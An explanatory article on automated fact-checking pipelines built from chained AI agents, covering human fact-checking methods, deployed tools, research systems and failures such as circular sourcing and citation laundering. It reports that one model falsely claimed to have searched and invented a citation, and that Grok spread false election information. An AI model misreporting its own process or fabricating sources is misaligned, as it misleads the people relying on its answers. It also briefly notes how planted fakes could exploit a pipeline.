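# Automated fact-checking with chained AI agents and how it fails

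## What an automated fact-checker made of AI agents does

Automated fact-checking uses computer programs to decide whether a statement is true and to show the evidence for the decision. The newest of these programs are chains of AI agents. One agent splits the statement into parts, another searches for documents, another reads them, and a last one rules on the statement, sometimes after arguing or voting with other agents. A *claim* is a statement that someone can check against evidence, and a *pipeline* is the whole chain of agents and ordinary programs that checks it.

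### What fact-checkers do, and why people automate it

The pipelines imitate human fact-checkers, a small profession whose members pick out claims that are spreading in public, investigate them, and publish the result with its sources. Lead Stories, a fact-checking website, describes its method in *How We Work*. Its writers first turn the claim into a question of the form "Is it true that X?" They then try to find where the claim first appeared, since something that began as fiction or satire is unlikely to be true. Next they check what evidence that first source cites and whether it supports the claim. They also try to reach the people named in the story, and they prefer a document to an article about the document. At least three people review every piece before it is published.

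*The commitments of the Code of Principles*, the International Fact-Checking Network's rulebook, requires members to use the best primary sources available. They must also check every key element of a claim against more than one named source, unless only one relevant source exists. The rule does not require those sources to be independent of each other. Experienced reporters check for independence without thinking about it, but a program does so only if somebody builds in that check.

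The main argument for automation is that there are too few fact-checkers. In the International Fact-Checking Network's *State of the Fact-Checkers Report 2025* (2026), a survey of 141 organisations, 61.7% had ten or fewer full-time employees and 38.3% had cut staff during 2025. Ryan (2026), in *2026 census*, counted 437 active fact-checking projects worldwide at the start of June 2026. Ten projects had started in 2025, while more than thirty had stopped. Liu, Abuadbba and colleagues (2025) argue in *Adversarial Attacks Against Automated Fact-Checking* that there is now more material online than people can check by hand.

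Professional fact-checkers mostly want AI to assist them. In the same survey, 53.3% of organisations had built AI tools into their work, most often for research. About 73% expected AI to play a supporting role over the next three years, and only 5.8% expected it to take the lead. The public has been less cautious. On the social network X, users can ask a chatbot such as Grok directly about a claim and get back a verdict with reasons (He, Li and colleagues, 2025, *FACT2FICTION*).

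### Models, agents, judges and verdicts

A *language model* is a program that has learned from a very large body of text to continue a passage with likely words. It can answer questions using what it learned, but its answers are fluent even when it hasn't learned the relevant facts.

An *agent* is a language model with a role, instructions and sometimes tools such as web search. The same model can act as several agents. In HerO 2, the pipeline described in *Team HUMANE at AVeriTeC 2025* (Yoon, Jung and colleagues, 2025), a single small model, Qwen3 8B, summarises documents, writes questions about them and then answers the questions, with only its instructions changing between tasks.

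*Retrieval* means finding documents or passages relevant to a claim. A pipeline's *evidence pool* is everything it can retrieve from, whether the open web or a fixed collection. In *retrieval-augmented generation*, a program retrieves passages and puts them in the model's prompt, so the model can use them to write its answer instead of relying on memory alone.

The *judge* is the agent that reads the retrieved evidence and gives a verdict. *AVeriTeC* (Schlichtkrull, Guo and Vlachos, 2023), a dataset of 4,568 real claims with evidence from the web, uses the four verdicts that are now usual. The first two are *supported* and *refuted*. *Not enough evidence*, also known as abstention, is for claims that the available evidence cannot settle. *Conflicting evidence* is for claims on which sources disagree, and also for claims that are technically true but mislead by leaving out context, which the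 full label calls "cherry-picking".

Abstaining from a verdict is different from refuting a claim, and human fact-checkers take some care to separate the two. If nothing shows whether X killed Y, Lead Stories will report in its headline that there is no evidence X did it, not that X is innocent.

### One claim through the chain

In June 2011, a letter circulated online in which the actor Sean Connery supposedly told Steve Jobs in 1998 that he would not appear in an Apple commercial. It circulated again when Connery died in October 2020. Atienza (2020), in *FACT CHECK*, traced it to Scoopertino, a website of invented news about Apple, and rated it false. Several groups of researchers have since used the claim that Connery refused the commercial in a letter as a worked example.

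A model on its own handles the claim poorly. Bakke and Heggelund (2025), in *(Fact) Check Your Bias*, gave it to Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model from 2024, and told the model to use only its own knowledge. The verdict, not enough evidence, was defensible, but the explanation said that "after conducting a thorough search" the model had found no credible source, although it had no means of searching. When Bakke and Heggelund told the same model to write a passage supporting the claim, it cited a 2008 biography of Jobs by Walter Isaacson for a story about Connery and the Apple II. Isaacson's biography came out in 2011, and the story looks invented.

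Across 500 claims, this model abstained on 47% when working from memory and on 2.4% inside a pipeline with retrieval. Larger models also benefit from evidence. In *ClaimCheck* (2025), GPT-4o gave the right verdict on 53.2% of claims without evidence and on 72.4% inside InFact, a pipeline with retrieval. GPT-4o dates from 2024, and the gap may be narrower for current models, which have more built-in knowledge.

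The chain itself is easiest to follow as a series of inputs and outputs. Before it starts, somebody or something must pick the claim out of the mass of public talk, a stage that Liu and colleagues call claim detection. In experiments a dataset usually supplies the claim ready-made. Lin, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Comprehensive Stage-wise Benchmarking of Large Language Models in Fact-Checking*, then write the rest as four steps, where C is the claim:

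1. C → c₁, …, cₖ (the model splits the claim into sub-claims)
2. C → w (a web search returns some text)
3. C, c₁, …, cₖ, w → e (the model summarises the evidence)
4. C, c₁, …, cₖ, e → r, y (the model writes a justification r and a verdict y)

The last line does not include the web text w, so the judge has to rely on a summary. If the summary omits the word "satirical", the judge cannot recover it.

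The splitting agent receives the Connery claim as one sentence and returns several *sub-claims*, often worded as questions. The obvious ones are "Did Apple want Connery for a commercial in 1998?" and "Did he write to Jobs?" A better one, which He and colleagues give as an example of what agents can produce, is about the type of source that first published the story.

The search agent receives the claim or a sub-claim and returns documents. Lin and colleagues search once, with the whole claim, and keep the title and snippet of the top result, while other pipelines search separately for each sub-claim. AVeriTeC supplies a fixed evidence pool of about 1,000 web articles per claim. HerO 2 searches this pool by having Llama 3.1 8B write an imaginary fact-checking article about the claim and then finding the ten real documents that most resemble it. This makes sense because a real fact-check has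 more in common with an imaginary one than with a claim of a dozen words. The order of the stages is not fixed, since HerO 2 writes its questions after the search and bases them on the documents it has found.

One document that Yoon and colleagues show for this claim describes an image of the letter that appeared online in June 2011. Qwen3 8B summarizes the document in a paragraph, describing the letter as part of a satirical article on Scoopertino. When asked next whether the letter was genuine, the same model answers that it was not, because Scoopertino regularly fabricates news about Apple.

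In this pipeline, the judge is a compressed version of the larger Qwen3 32B. It receives the claim and the ten best question-answer pairs, and returns one of the four verdicts. Given the answer about Scoopertino, a judge should return *refuted*. Many pipelines also produce a *justification*, a short text that explains how the evidence leads to the verdict.

The document that HerO 2 retrieved opens with the same sentence as the article about the letter on Snopes, a long-established fact-checking site. A person had already found Scoopertino, recognised it as satire and written that down, and the pipeline retrieved that work. This is useful and may be enough for old rumours, but tracing a new rumour that nobody has investigated is a different ability. Schlichtkrull and colleagues tried to keep such ready-made answers out of their dataset by barring the original fact-check as evidence and restricting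 searches to pages older than the claim. Even so, about 6% of the answers in one part of the dataset came from fact-checking sites, mainly because another organisation had checked the same claim earlier.

### How a checker that counts pages goes wrong

If the splitting agent had not produced the question about the first publisher, and the pipeline had looked only for other pages repeating the story, it would have found plenty of them in June 2011.

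Scoopertino's *EXPOSED*, the original article, looks like a sourced report. It attributes the story to a new book, due in shops on 27 June, by Frederica Woods, a former Apple marketing executive. Both the book and the letter are fictional. John Willshire, a British marketing executive, then tweeted the letter, believing it was real. According to The Drum's *Fake Sean Connery letter to Steve Jobs leads to Twittermania* (2011), his link went to a separate page that held the letter, and thousands of people passed it on. Anyone who followed the link saw the letter without the joke article around it.

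The film site JoBlo reported the story as fact. Its version says Jobs's lawyers sent a proof of the advertisement to Connery's representatives, a detail absent from Scoopertino's article. Extra details like this make a copy harder to recognise, because a program that compares texts may count it as an independent source. JoBlo later put a note at the top admitting that the documents were fabricated, but an older copy in a pipeline's evidence pool would not include the note.

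A checker that counts agreeing pages finds that the tweets, the page with the letter and a film site all agree, so it returns *supported*. But they all have the same *origin*, the first document or witness from which the others took the statement, and in this case the origin is a joke.

The checker must find the story's origin and also recognise what it is. One copy of JoBlo's article ends with a credit to Scoopertino, and a program with no information about Scoopertino could treat the credit as a sign of good sourcing. A program that traced the story one step further would reach Woods's book and might stop there. Debunkings can also be incomplete. Cult of Mac, an Apple news site, called the story untrue but said it was unclear who had created the hoax.

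By now the debunkings of the Connery story may well outnumber the retellings, so a checker that merely counted pages would probably get it right. The same checker might have got it wrong if it had run before the debunkings accumulated.

Three failures in particular threaten pipelines of agents. *Circular sourcing* is counting several sources as independent confirmation when they all trace back to one origin, sometimes the checker's own earlier output. *Citation laundering* happens when a weak or invented source comes to look reliable because more respected sources cite it. *Agreement on fabricated evidence* happens when several agents accept a document with made-up content and their agreement is mistaken for confirmation.

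### From trained classifiers to teams of agents

The idea of automating fact-checking in stages dates back to at least 2014, when the computer scientists Andreas Vlachos and Sebastian Riedel described human fact-checking as a sequence of tasks, each of which a program might take over. The field grew quickly once it had enough training examples. For *FEVER* (2018), Thorne, Vlachos and colleagues altered sentences from Wikipedia to produce 185,445 claims for programs to check against Wikipedia. *The Fact Extraction and VERification (FEVER) Shared Task* (2018) describes a public contest in which entrants had to both find the evidence and judge the claim.

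Pipelines of that period joined separate programs, each of which did one task. A retriever found passages, often with BM25, a formula that ranks documents by the words they share with a query. A trained classifier then decided whether the passages supported the claim. According to *Context Shapes LLMs Retrieval-Augmented Fact-Checking Effectiveness* (2026), classification improved markedly with the move from earlier neural networks to models like BERT, which are good at interpreting text but do not generate it. Because such a classifier outputs only a label, it can misjudge a claim but cannot invent text such as a biography.

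Once language models could write, a single model with a search engine could do most of the work. The program in *Evidence-backed Fact Checking using RAG and Few-Shot In-Context Learning with LLMs* (2024) is typical of this second period. It turns the claim and every document into lists of numbers that represent their meaning, picks the three documents closest to the claim, and has a model extract the answer to a question from those three. When asked about Connery's letter, it answered that the letter was fabricated for a satirical article on Scoopertino.

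In the third period, which overlaps with the second, several agents share the work and can keep searching after they start judging the claim. *How Robust Are Automated Fact-Checking Systems?* (2026) describes this as a change in what controls the search: in agentic systems such as FIRE and DEFAME, the component that verifies the claim also directs the retrieval. That component can read the results, identify what is missing and search again, but if it misreads the first document, it may base its next three searches on that mistake. The 2024 program had already checked the Connery claim with three documents and without multiple agents, so the argument for using agents depends on claims whose decisive page is harder to find.

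## Systems in use and systems proposed

Professional fact-checkers mostly use AI to find claims, then check them themselves. Chains of agents that search, judge and return a verdict are mostly research prototypes, although chatbots and a few websites already give verdicts to anyone who asks.

### Tools that leave the verdict to people

Full Fact, a British fact-checking charity, has built machine-learning tools since 2016 and licenses them to others. It says more than 40 fact-checking organisations in 30 countries use them every day. On a typical weekday, the tools process about a third of a million sentences from sources such as news sites, live television, podcasts and social media.

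A classifier built on BERT labels each sentence by the kind of claim it makes and drops kinds that fact-checkers can't use, such as predictions, reducing hundreds of thousands of sentences to tens of thousands. Another program compares the rest with claims that Full Fact has already checked, to find old falsehoods that have been reworded. The matching now uses a generative model, which needs far fewer training examples and so adapts more easily to other languages. A journalist then investigates the claims the software finds.

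Full Fact's *How AI can help fact checkers* explains why the software stops there. The charity asks models who is claiming what in an article, or whether two claims mean the same thing, because the text contains the answer. It never asks a model whether a claim is true, because it thinks no model can answer that reliably. This argument is strongest against a model working from memory. In a pipeline with retrieval, the judging model only needs to decide whether a retrieved text supports the claim. But a text can support a false claim, as Scoopertino's article did, so somebody still has to decide whether to believe the text.

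Recent versions of the tools also influence which claims fact-checkers see. A newsletter from the International Fact-Checking Network describes the tools offered to American newsrooms before the 2026 midterm elections. Generative models now estimate how much harm a claim might do, and editors can choose to see the claims rated most harmful first. Fact-checkers still decide what to investigate and publish. But they may never see a claim that the model wrongly rates as harmless, and this kind of error produces no wrong verdict that anyone could notice.

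During the European Parliament election of June 2024, the Danish fact-checking organisation TjekDet piloted a program that transcribes live speech, picks out claims and checks them during the event. The program helped staff catch important claims they would otherwise have missed.

Volunteers decide which Community Notes appear publicly on X. Users write short corrections to posts, and a note appears only if raters who usually disagree with each other find it helpful. In July 2025 X began a pilot in which AI programs could write notes under the same rule. Raters see the finished note but are not required to open its sources.

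### Checkers that answer the public

Nobody reviews Grok's answers to users on X before they appear, and its record in 2024 and 2025 was poor. In August 2024, after Joe Biden had left the presidential race, Grok gave wrong information about ballot deadlines in nine US states, according to the German broadcaster DW. Minnesota's secretary of state complained in a public letter that it had generated false headlines saying Kamala Harris was ineligible in several states. The Star's *Hey chatbot, is this true?* (2025), a report from the news agency AFP, describes users who turned to chatbots during the four-day conflict between India and Pakistan and encountered more falsehoods. Full Fact's *Five lessons from our fact checking in 2025* reports two British cases. In September Grok wrongly dated a police video of a London rally to 2020, and in November it mistook fake images of an attack on a train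 for real ones.

These are individual errors, and a busy chatbot will make some however accurate it is. NewsGuard (2025), a company that rates the reliability of news sources, came closer to measuring an error rate. In June 2025 it tested 11 chatbots on false claims then in circulation and collected 330 responses. Of these, 198 (60%) debunked the claim, 94 (28%) contained false information and 38 (12%) gave no real answer. The most widely repeated claim was that China had sent a military plane into Iran.

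NewsGuard reports a "fail rate" of 40%, which counts both false answers and non-answers. This penalizes a fact-checker for abstaining, which is often the right response to a story a few hours old. The audit used only false claims, so it can't show how often a chatbot calls a true claim false. The figures are for the models of mid-2025, and the chatbots have newer ones now.

The website Lenz shows much more of its working than a chatbot does. Two AI advocates argue for and against a claim and rebut each other, and then three AI reviewers assess the logic, the context and the sources. Lenz checked the claim that researchers invented a disease called bixonimania and that AI systems then treated it as real. The logic reviewer scored the claim 7 out of 10, "mostly true", while the other two scored it 4 and 5, "misleading". Lenz published the same score and verdict as the logic reviewer, with a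 low-confidence label, although the three scores average 5.3.

The same check lists 19 sources, 12 supporting and none refuting. Nine of the 12 are about AI and false medical content in general and don't mention the disease. The other three are a preprint describing the experiment, a social media post and an entry called "LLM Background Knowledge", which is a model's own memory listed as a source. The source reviewer objected to the post and the memory entry, but both stayed in the count. A reader who sees "12 supporting" may therefore be looking at one piece of evidence, though one check isn't enough to tell how often this happens.

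Verso's *Big If True* is a free set of instructions for Anthropic's model Claude, built for writers checking their own drafts. The instructions tell Claude to mark a claim as supported only if two independent sources agree or one definitive source settles it. In Verso's own tests, Claude extracted more claims and flagged fewer incorrectly with the instructions than without them. The independence rule is stricter than the International Fact-Checking Network's code, which calls only for more than one source. It is also hard to apply to embellished copies such as JoBlo's version of the Connery story.

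### Eighty-two photos overnight

*Manual fact-checking is over* (Mike Caulfield, 2026) argues for handing fact-checking to AI agents. Caulfield, who has eight years' experience building automated fact-checkers, put together a new agent loop in about a month and tuned it on a couple of hundred examples. One night in November 2026 he ran it on 82 photos from X, some fake, some real, and some real but presented with a false story. The run took until morning.

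One image supposedly showed Justin Bieber and Selena Gomez as children in 2004, buying the video game *San Andreas*. The agent found an interview from March 2011 in which Gomez said she had known Bieber for about two years. It also noticed Xbox copies of the game on the shelf behind the boy, and found the publisher's announcement that the Xbox edition would be released in North America in June 2005. For a picture of the wrestler John Cena in a red dress, the agent found the original photograph, taken on a film set in Melbourne, and matched the truck's taillight, a white car and the pattern on the wall. In both cases the agent made good use of specific evidence and did not rely on how many pages agreed.

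Caulfield read all 82 checks and calls them "far beyond what even one person in a thousand could do". Many of the checks rely on older fact-checks, which he considers normal because human fact-checkers do the same. He predicts that by mid-2027 every fact-checker will be supervising a largely automated process that handles claims in batches. He expects the profession to thrive.

He also says that the results need human validation. The agent could not read SynthID, a hidden watermark in some AI-generated images, so he checked a few photos for it by hand, which took about thirty seconds. His post doesn't name the model or count the errors, and he chose his examples because they impressed him. At ten minutes a photo, a person would need nearly fourteen hours to validate one night's output.

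In August, Full Fact (2026) published tests of chatbots running on three Gemini models, ChatGPT 5 and Grok 4. Over five months, its staff asked them about fake content and false claims circulating online, and recorded 39 major errors. Some of the answers later improved. Some errors came before Full Fact had published its own article on the claim and others came after, so a lack of evidence on the web can't explain all of them.

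The two accounts are compatible. Full Fact put questions to general-purpose chatbots, whereas Caulfield's agent had a night to work, a bank of examples and a procedure designed for the task. The models may also differ, since OpenAI and Google both released stronger ones between August and November. Neither account gives an error rate, because Full Fact collected failures and Caulfield picked out successes. Caulfield is probably right that agents will do most of the searching, given that AI-generated fakes alone make up nearly a quarter of what Full Fact checks, according to its report *What's the harm?* (2026). How closely a person must read the agents' output depends on how often it is wrong, so the obvious next step is for somebody other than Caulfield to count the errors in those 82 checks.

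### RealTiCheck and the day-old claim

RealTiCheck is a research pipeline whose errors have been measured. Arya, Yenne and Kumar (2026), in *Designing an Automated Fact-Checking Pipeline for Recent Claims*, built it for claims less than a day old, when evidence is scarce and still changing. Older fact-checks are less useful for such claims. Arya and colleagues cite a finding that Snopes and PolitiFact, two large American fact-checking sites, overlapped on only 6.5% of claims between 2016 and 2022, so even an established claim may have only one human fact-check to reuse.

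The pipeline searches the web for news about the claim and filters what it finds. A language model reads the remaining evidence, and a rule combines the results into one of two verdicts, "supported" or "not supported". There is no separate verdict for abstention, so a claim that the evidence contradicts gets the same "not supported" verdict as a claim that nobody has yet reported on.

On existing test sets RealTiCheck reached a *macro-F1* of 0.81. The measure is built up from two simpler ones, here for the verdict "supported":

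- Precision: P = claims correctly labelled supported ÷ all claims labelled supported
- Recall: R = claims correctly labelled supported ÷ all claims that should have that label
- F1 = 2PR ÷ (P + R)

Precision falls when the pipeline accepts claims it should not, and recall falls when it misses claims it should accept. F1 is high only when both are high. Macro-F1 is the plain average of the F1 scores for each verdict, so a rare verdict counts as much as a common one. A macro-F1 of 0.81 could come from an F1 of 0.90 on supported claims and 0.72 on unsupported ones. It does not mean the pipeline is right 81% of the time.

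Much of the score comes from filtering the evidence, especially for relevance. Using only mainstream news improved macro-F1 by 5.9%, using only relevant documents improved it by 14.7%, and doing both improved it by 19.1%. These look like relative gains on a starting score of 0.68, which would rise to 0.72, 0.78 and 0.81. The mainstream filter would hurt in some cases, since rumours often start on a small site or in a single post, and a pipeline that discards the original can't detect that it was a joke.

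Arya and colleagues also compared ways of combining the evidence and were surprised to find that majority voting was often worse than a threshold, which accepts a claim once a set share of the evidence supports it. A likely reason is that news articles often don't mention the exact point at issue. If three of ten articles confirm a detail and the other seven leave it out, a majority rule rejects the claim and a 25% threshold accepts it.

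Arya and colleagues then compared the pipeline's verdicts with those of seven professional fact-checkers, who checked 174 claims, each less than 24 hours old, over six days. At a threshold of 75%, precision on supported claims was 0.88, meaning that the fact-checkers agreed with about 88 of every 100 claims the pipeline called supported. At a threshold of 25%, F1 on supported claims was 0.83, and it reached 0.87 on claims where the fact-checkers were unanimous. A newsroom could use the high threshold on ordinary days to avoid accepting false claims, and a setting with higher recall during a crisis.

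These figures are respectable for such fresh claims, but they are easy to overrate. They describe only the supported class, and fact-checkers usually care more about the other class. The score also depends on the mix of claims. If 70% of a batch deserved the label "supported", a program that gave every claim that label would have an F1 of 0.82. The fact-checkers also judged each claim on the evidence available at the time, so if the early reports were wrong, they and the pipeline could have made the same mistake.

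The articles also need to be independent. If eight of ten repeat one news agency's report, 80% of the evidence supports the claim, so the claim passes even the strict threshold with only one source behind it. The relevance filter wouldn't remove the copies, since all eight are relevant.

In December 2026, the University of California San Diego announced RealTiCheck as a tool to help professional fact-checkers, in a release that Targeted News Service carried. RealTiCheck's code is public.

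### Fixed stages, changing plans and memory

Other research pipelines differ mainly in how much the agents can change their plan partway through. InFact (2024) takes every claim through the same stages. A language model interprets the claim, writes ten questions about it and proposes search queries for each question. Each query returns five results from AVeriTeC's fixed evidence pool. The model answers the questions from those results, gives a verdict and writes a justification. The fixed order makes the pipeline easy to inspect, because a reader can see which question went wrong. But the model writes all ten questions before it sees any evidence, so it can't revise the last seven if the third answer reveals that the story began on a satirical site.

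DEFAME handles images as well as text. The model plans which tools to use, such as web search and reverse image search, reads the results, adds what is useful to a running report and attempts a verdict. If the verdict is "not enough evidence", it makes a new plan and searches again before giving that as its final answer. But the loop has no similar response to bad evidence. A convincing fake that seems to settle the claim ends the search early, and someone could exploit this by planting one deliberately.

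*ClaimCheck* also runs further searches when needed. It searches the live web and uses a very small model, Qwen3 4B. Its public demonstration site puts it a little closer to use than most prototypes.

These pipelines start from scratch with each claim, whereas MERMAID (Cao, He and colleagues, 2026) keeps the evidence from earlier claims. It has two agents, a Decomposer and an Executor. The Decomposer rewrites the claim as triplets of subject, relation and object, so the Connery claim might become "Connery, refused, Apple commercial", and adds topic keywords. The Executor then repeatedly writes down a thought, calls a tool to search Wikipedia, Google or scientific papers, reads the result and decides what to do next. If it hasn't reached a verdict after five steps, the program forces one.

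After the check, the program stores the useful evidence under the names of the people and things in the claim, together with the search query and the time. If a later claim mentions Connery, the program searches this memory first. It uses BM25 to find passages, then keeps the sentences closest in meaning to the claim.

With GPT-5-mini, a small model from 2025, the memory cut tool calls across five datasets from 1,840 to 948 and raised macro-F1 by 0.02 to 0.06. Removing the Decomposer lowered macro-F1 by 0.03 on each of the three datasets where Cao and colleagues tested this, because the Executor then wrote vaguer searches.

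A pipeline's overall design affects its score less than the model it uses. When both used GPT-4o, MERMAID beat FIRE, an earlier pipeline that also searches repeatedly, by 0.03 on one dataset and by 0.01 on two others. Within MERMAID, replacing Llama 3.1 8B with GPT-5-mini raised the score by 0.25 to 0.29 on the same datasets. A difference of 0.01 is also small compared with the errors in the datasets' labels. Cao and colleagues reviewed 166 cases in which GPT-5-mini disagreed with the official label and sided with the model in about half of them.

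In one of their experiments, GPT-5-mini built up a memory on one dataset, and Llama 3.1 8B then used that memory to check the same claims without any search tools. Llama's macro-F1 rose from 0.54 to 0.65. A weak model can evidently do much better with evidence stored by a stronger one. But a bad document that one agent accepts also becomes evidence for the next agent and the next claim. Stored evidence also goes out of date, as an old copy of JoBlo's article would, and the time stamp helps only if the program uses it to decide when to search again.

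A pipeline for claims about tobacco, published in December 2025, limits the problem of bad sources by using sources chosen in advance. It has three agents, all running on GPT-4.1. One classifies the claim as being about health effects, science, policy or statistics. Another looks for evidence from authorities such as the World Health Organization and Cochrane, which publishes reviews of medical research. The last agent scores the claim on five dimensions and combines the scores into a credibility score from 0 to 100, which falls into one of five levels.

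Experts spent two to four hours on each of 20 claims, and the pipeline took under seven seconds. Its scores differed from theirs by 6.25 points on average. It chose the same level for 14 of the 20 claims and was within one level for 19. Cohen's kappa, which measures agreement beyond chance, was 0.68 (95% confidence interval 0.52 to 0.84), where 1 is perfect agreement. The approach is promising, but 20 claims are too few to conclude much more.

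The pipeline tended to rate claims as slightly too credible, which is the wrong way to err for a tool meant to catch misinformation. On average, it scored claims 3.25 points higher than the experts did, and it never used the lowest level, "highly unlikely", which the experts gave to two claims.

The first six rows of the table are tools that people already use, and the last five are research pipelines.

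| System | What the programs or agents do | Evidence | Who decides the verdict | Human review |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full Fact's tools | Find, label and match claims | Earlier fact-checks, for matching | A journalist | Yes, a person does the checking |
| AI note writers on X | Write a note about a post | Sources the writer finds | The note's author, an AI program | Raters decide whether the note appears |
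| Grok on X | One chatbot answers a question | Web, posts and the model's memory | Grok | None before the answer appears |
| Lenz | Two advocates argue, three reviewers score | Web pages and a model's memory | The AI panel | None shown |
| Verso's *Big If True* | Claude extracts and checks claims in a draft | Primary sources and the live web | Claude | The writer of the draft |
| Caulfield's loop | Searches, compares images, writes the check | Web, posts and older fact-checks | The agent | Caulfield, afterwards |
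| RealTiCheck | Searches, filters and assesses evidence | News articles | A threshold rule | Meant to assist fact-checkers |
| InFact | Writes questions, searches, answers, judges | AVeriTeC's fixed pool | The judge | None |
| DEFAME | Plans, uses tools, reports, judges | Web and image searches | The judge, which can reopen the search | None |
| MERMAID | Decomposer and Executor | Wikipedia, web, papers and stored evidence | The Executor | None |
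| Tobacco pipeline | Classifies, verifies, scores | Health authorities and medical research | The scoring agent | None, except in the test |

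## Splitting a claim and searching for evidence

Most of the pipelines described so far split a claim before searching for evidence. The split determines what the search agent looks for, and the search determines what the judge can read, so a mistake in either step can produce a wrong verdict however good the judge is.

### One claim into several

Trinh, Nguyen and Hy (2025), in *Towards Robust Fact-Checking*, give a typical example. The first of their four agents receives the claim that the sumo wrestler Toyozakura Toshiaki fixed matches, which in 2011 ended a career begun in 1989. It returns four sub-claims:

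1. Toyozakura was a sumo wrestler.
2. He committed match-fixing.
3. His career ended in 2011.
4. His career started in 1989.

The agent discards any sub-claim that is an opinion or too vague to check, and a second agent writes several search queries for each of the rest. The pipeline calls the whole claim supported only if every sub-claim is supported. This rule is common and sensible, because a claim with a false part is not true. But none of the four sub-claims includes the original assertion that match-fixing ended his career. If he had fixed matches but retired because of a bad knee, all four would be true and the original claim would be false.

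Requiring every sub-claim to pass also lets small errors add up. Suppose a claim has ten sub-claims, and the judge gets each one right 95% of the time, independently of the others. The chance that it gets all ten right is 0.95¹⁰, or about 60%, so the pipeline would reject about 40% of true claims. It would rarely accept a claim with one false part, because the judge would have to miss that part and get the other nine right (0.05 × 0.95⁹, or about 3%). The errors may cluster, for instance when all ten sub-claims depend on one bad article. The pipeline would then accept more than 60% of true claims, up to a limit of 95%.

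*Decomposition Dilemmas* (Hu, Long and Wang, 2024) uses a softer rule. The judge gives each sub-claim a score between 0 and 1, and the pipeline accepts the claim if their harmonic mean, an average that low values pull down sharply, is above 0.5. If two sub-claims score 0.95 and a third scores 0.10, the mean is 0.25 and the claim fails. If nine score 0.95 and a tenth scores 0.10, the mean is 10 ÷ (9/0.95 + 1/0.10), or 0.51, and the claim passes. So the same low-scoring sub-claim can make a claim fail or not, depending on how finely the first agent split the rest.

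### When splitting helps and when it hurts

Hu and colleagues found that splitting a claim mostly helps weak judges and harms strong ones, although it should make the work easier because "he committed match-fixing" is simpler to check than the full sentence. They measured balanced accuracy, the average of a judge's accuracy on supported claims and on unsupported ones, which is 50% for a judge that always gives the same verdict. They split claims from Wikipedia using a prompt called FActScore, which aims for the smallest possible facts and produced about four per claim. With these sub-claims, AlignScore, a weak judge, improved from 54.8% to 56.9%. MiniCheck, a stronger judge built to check statements against documents, fell from 80.0% to 71.1%.

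Their explanation is a trade-off, which they write roughly like this:

gain = A(part) × (1 − E) − A(whole) × (1 − e)

A is the judge's accuracy on an input of a given complexity, e is the chance that a single search misleads it, and E is the larger chance of error from splitting the claim and running all the extra searches. With invented values of e = 0.05 and E = 0.15, splitting raises overall accuracy by about 7 points for a weak judge that is 60% accurate on whole claims and 75% on parts, but lowers it by about 4 points for a strong judge that is 85% accurate on whole claims and 90% on parts.

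Longer texts gain more from splitting. In one experiment, Hu and colleagues built texts from one to nine statements taken from Bing Chat's answers and had GPT-4o split each text into a fixed number of sub-claims. For single statements, F1 fell steadily from 0.94 with no splitting to 0.85 with nine sub-claims. For texts of five statements, it rose from 0.75 with no splitting to 0.86 with three sub-claims, then fell to 0.79 with nine. The best number of sub-claims was never higher than the number of statements.

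Hu and colleagues also read cases where splitting had turned a right verdict into a wrong one, and sorted the errors into lost context, ambiguity, needless fragments and altered meaning. The missing cause in the sumo example is lost context. Another of their examples is a text about the Su-57, a Russian fighter jet. The text ends by saying that the jet's success will depend on factors such as its performance in combat. FActScore turned part of this into "One factor is its performance in combat situations", which nobody can check without knowing what it is a factor in. VeriScore, a prompt that keeps only checkable facts, dropped the whole sentence. Some of these errors are easy to fix. When a model checked FActScore's sub-claims for them and rewrote the sub-claims, GPT-4o-mini's balanced accuracy as a judge on one set of ChatGPT answers rose from 57.9% to 67.0%, slightly above its 65.3% without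 splitting.

Questions can also take part of the claim for granted. *If We May De-Presuppose* (Roy Dipta and Ferraro, 2025) gives the example of a claim that a Bollywood film won the Oscar in 1928. A model may ask which Bollywood film won, or whether any did, and miss that the first Oscars were held in 1929. The paper adds a second prompt that rewrites each question as a chain, asking whether there was an Oscar in 1928, if so whether a Bollywood film won it, and if so which one. With QwQ-32B on biomedical claims, asking questions raised balanced accuracy from 72.3% to 76.7% under one prompt, and removing the assumptions raised it to 77.7%. On Wikipedia claims, the rewriting lowered it from 78.2% to 76.4% under the same prompt, so the benefit is small and inconsistent.

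Hu and colleagues tested only judges from 2024 or earlier. *MiniCheck* (2024), which introduced the judge of that name, reports that splitting claims barely changed GPT-4's results and cost two to four times as much. Today's strongest models should gain even less from splitting short claims, by Hu and colleagues' reasoning.

Akhter, Ruggeri and colleagues (2026), in *The Alignment Bottleneck in Decomposition-Based Claim Verification*, tested a newer but still small model, Qwen3 14B, and found that the benefit of splitting a claim depends on how the evidence is arranged. They collected 399 rumours posted on Twitter during five breaking news events, split them into 1,169 sub-claims, and had annotators judge each sub-claim and mark the sentences that settled it. The model had a macro-F1 of 0.564 when it read each claim whole with all its evidence. This rose to 0.627 when each sub-claim came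 with its own marked sentences and the annotators' verdict on it. When each sub-claim was followed by the full evidence, the score was only 0.587, even with the annotators' verdicts.

The 0.627 score overstates the benefit of splitting, because the model already had the right answer for every part. Without those answers, it scored 0.549 on the same marked sentences, which is worse than not splitting. When Qwen3 had to judge the parts first, the final score was 0.596 with the marked sentences and 0.434 with the full evidence repeated. A pipeline that splits a claim but searches only once, with the whole claim, resembles that last case. Splitting is more likely to help when the pipeline searches separately for each sub-claim, provided the searches find the right passages.

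Akhter and colleagues also argue that abstaining on a sub-claim does less harm than guessing. A graph neural network, an older type of model, abstained on 35% of sub-claims and was much worse than Qwen3 at judging them, yet its verdicts led to nearly the same final score, 0.584. That score varied a lot between runs, so the evidence for this is weak.

### Training an agent to split

If the right degree of splitting depends on the judge, an agent could learn it from the judge. *Optimizing Decomposition for Optimal Claim Verification* (2025) trains DyDecomp, a small program that decides how far to split, but leaves the splitting model fixed. *Distill and Align Decomposition for Enhanced Claim Verification* (Magomere, Kochkina and colleagues, 2026) trains the splitting model. Llama 3.1 8B first learns to imitate splits written by the much larger Llama 3.1 405B. During reinforcement learning,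 it then writes several splits of the same sentence, and the training makes the higher-scoring ones more likely. A split scores well if it has the right format, if it leads the judge to the right verdict, and if another model approves its quality, for example because each sub-claim makes sense on its own.

The table gives averages over six test settings. MiniCheck was the judge for every splitter except DyDecomp, which kept its original judge.

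| Splitter | Sub-claims per input | Macro-F1 |
|---|---|---|
| FActScore prompt, Llama 3.1 8B | 22.9 | 65.5% |
| DyDecomp, Llama 3 70B | 1.7 | 65.9% |
| New prompt, Llama 3.1 8B before training | 7.8 | 69.2% |
| VeriScore prompt, Llama 3.1 8B | 8.3 | 69.8% |
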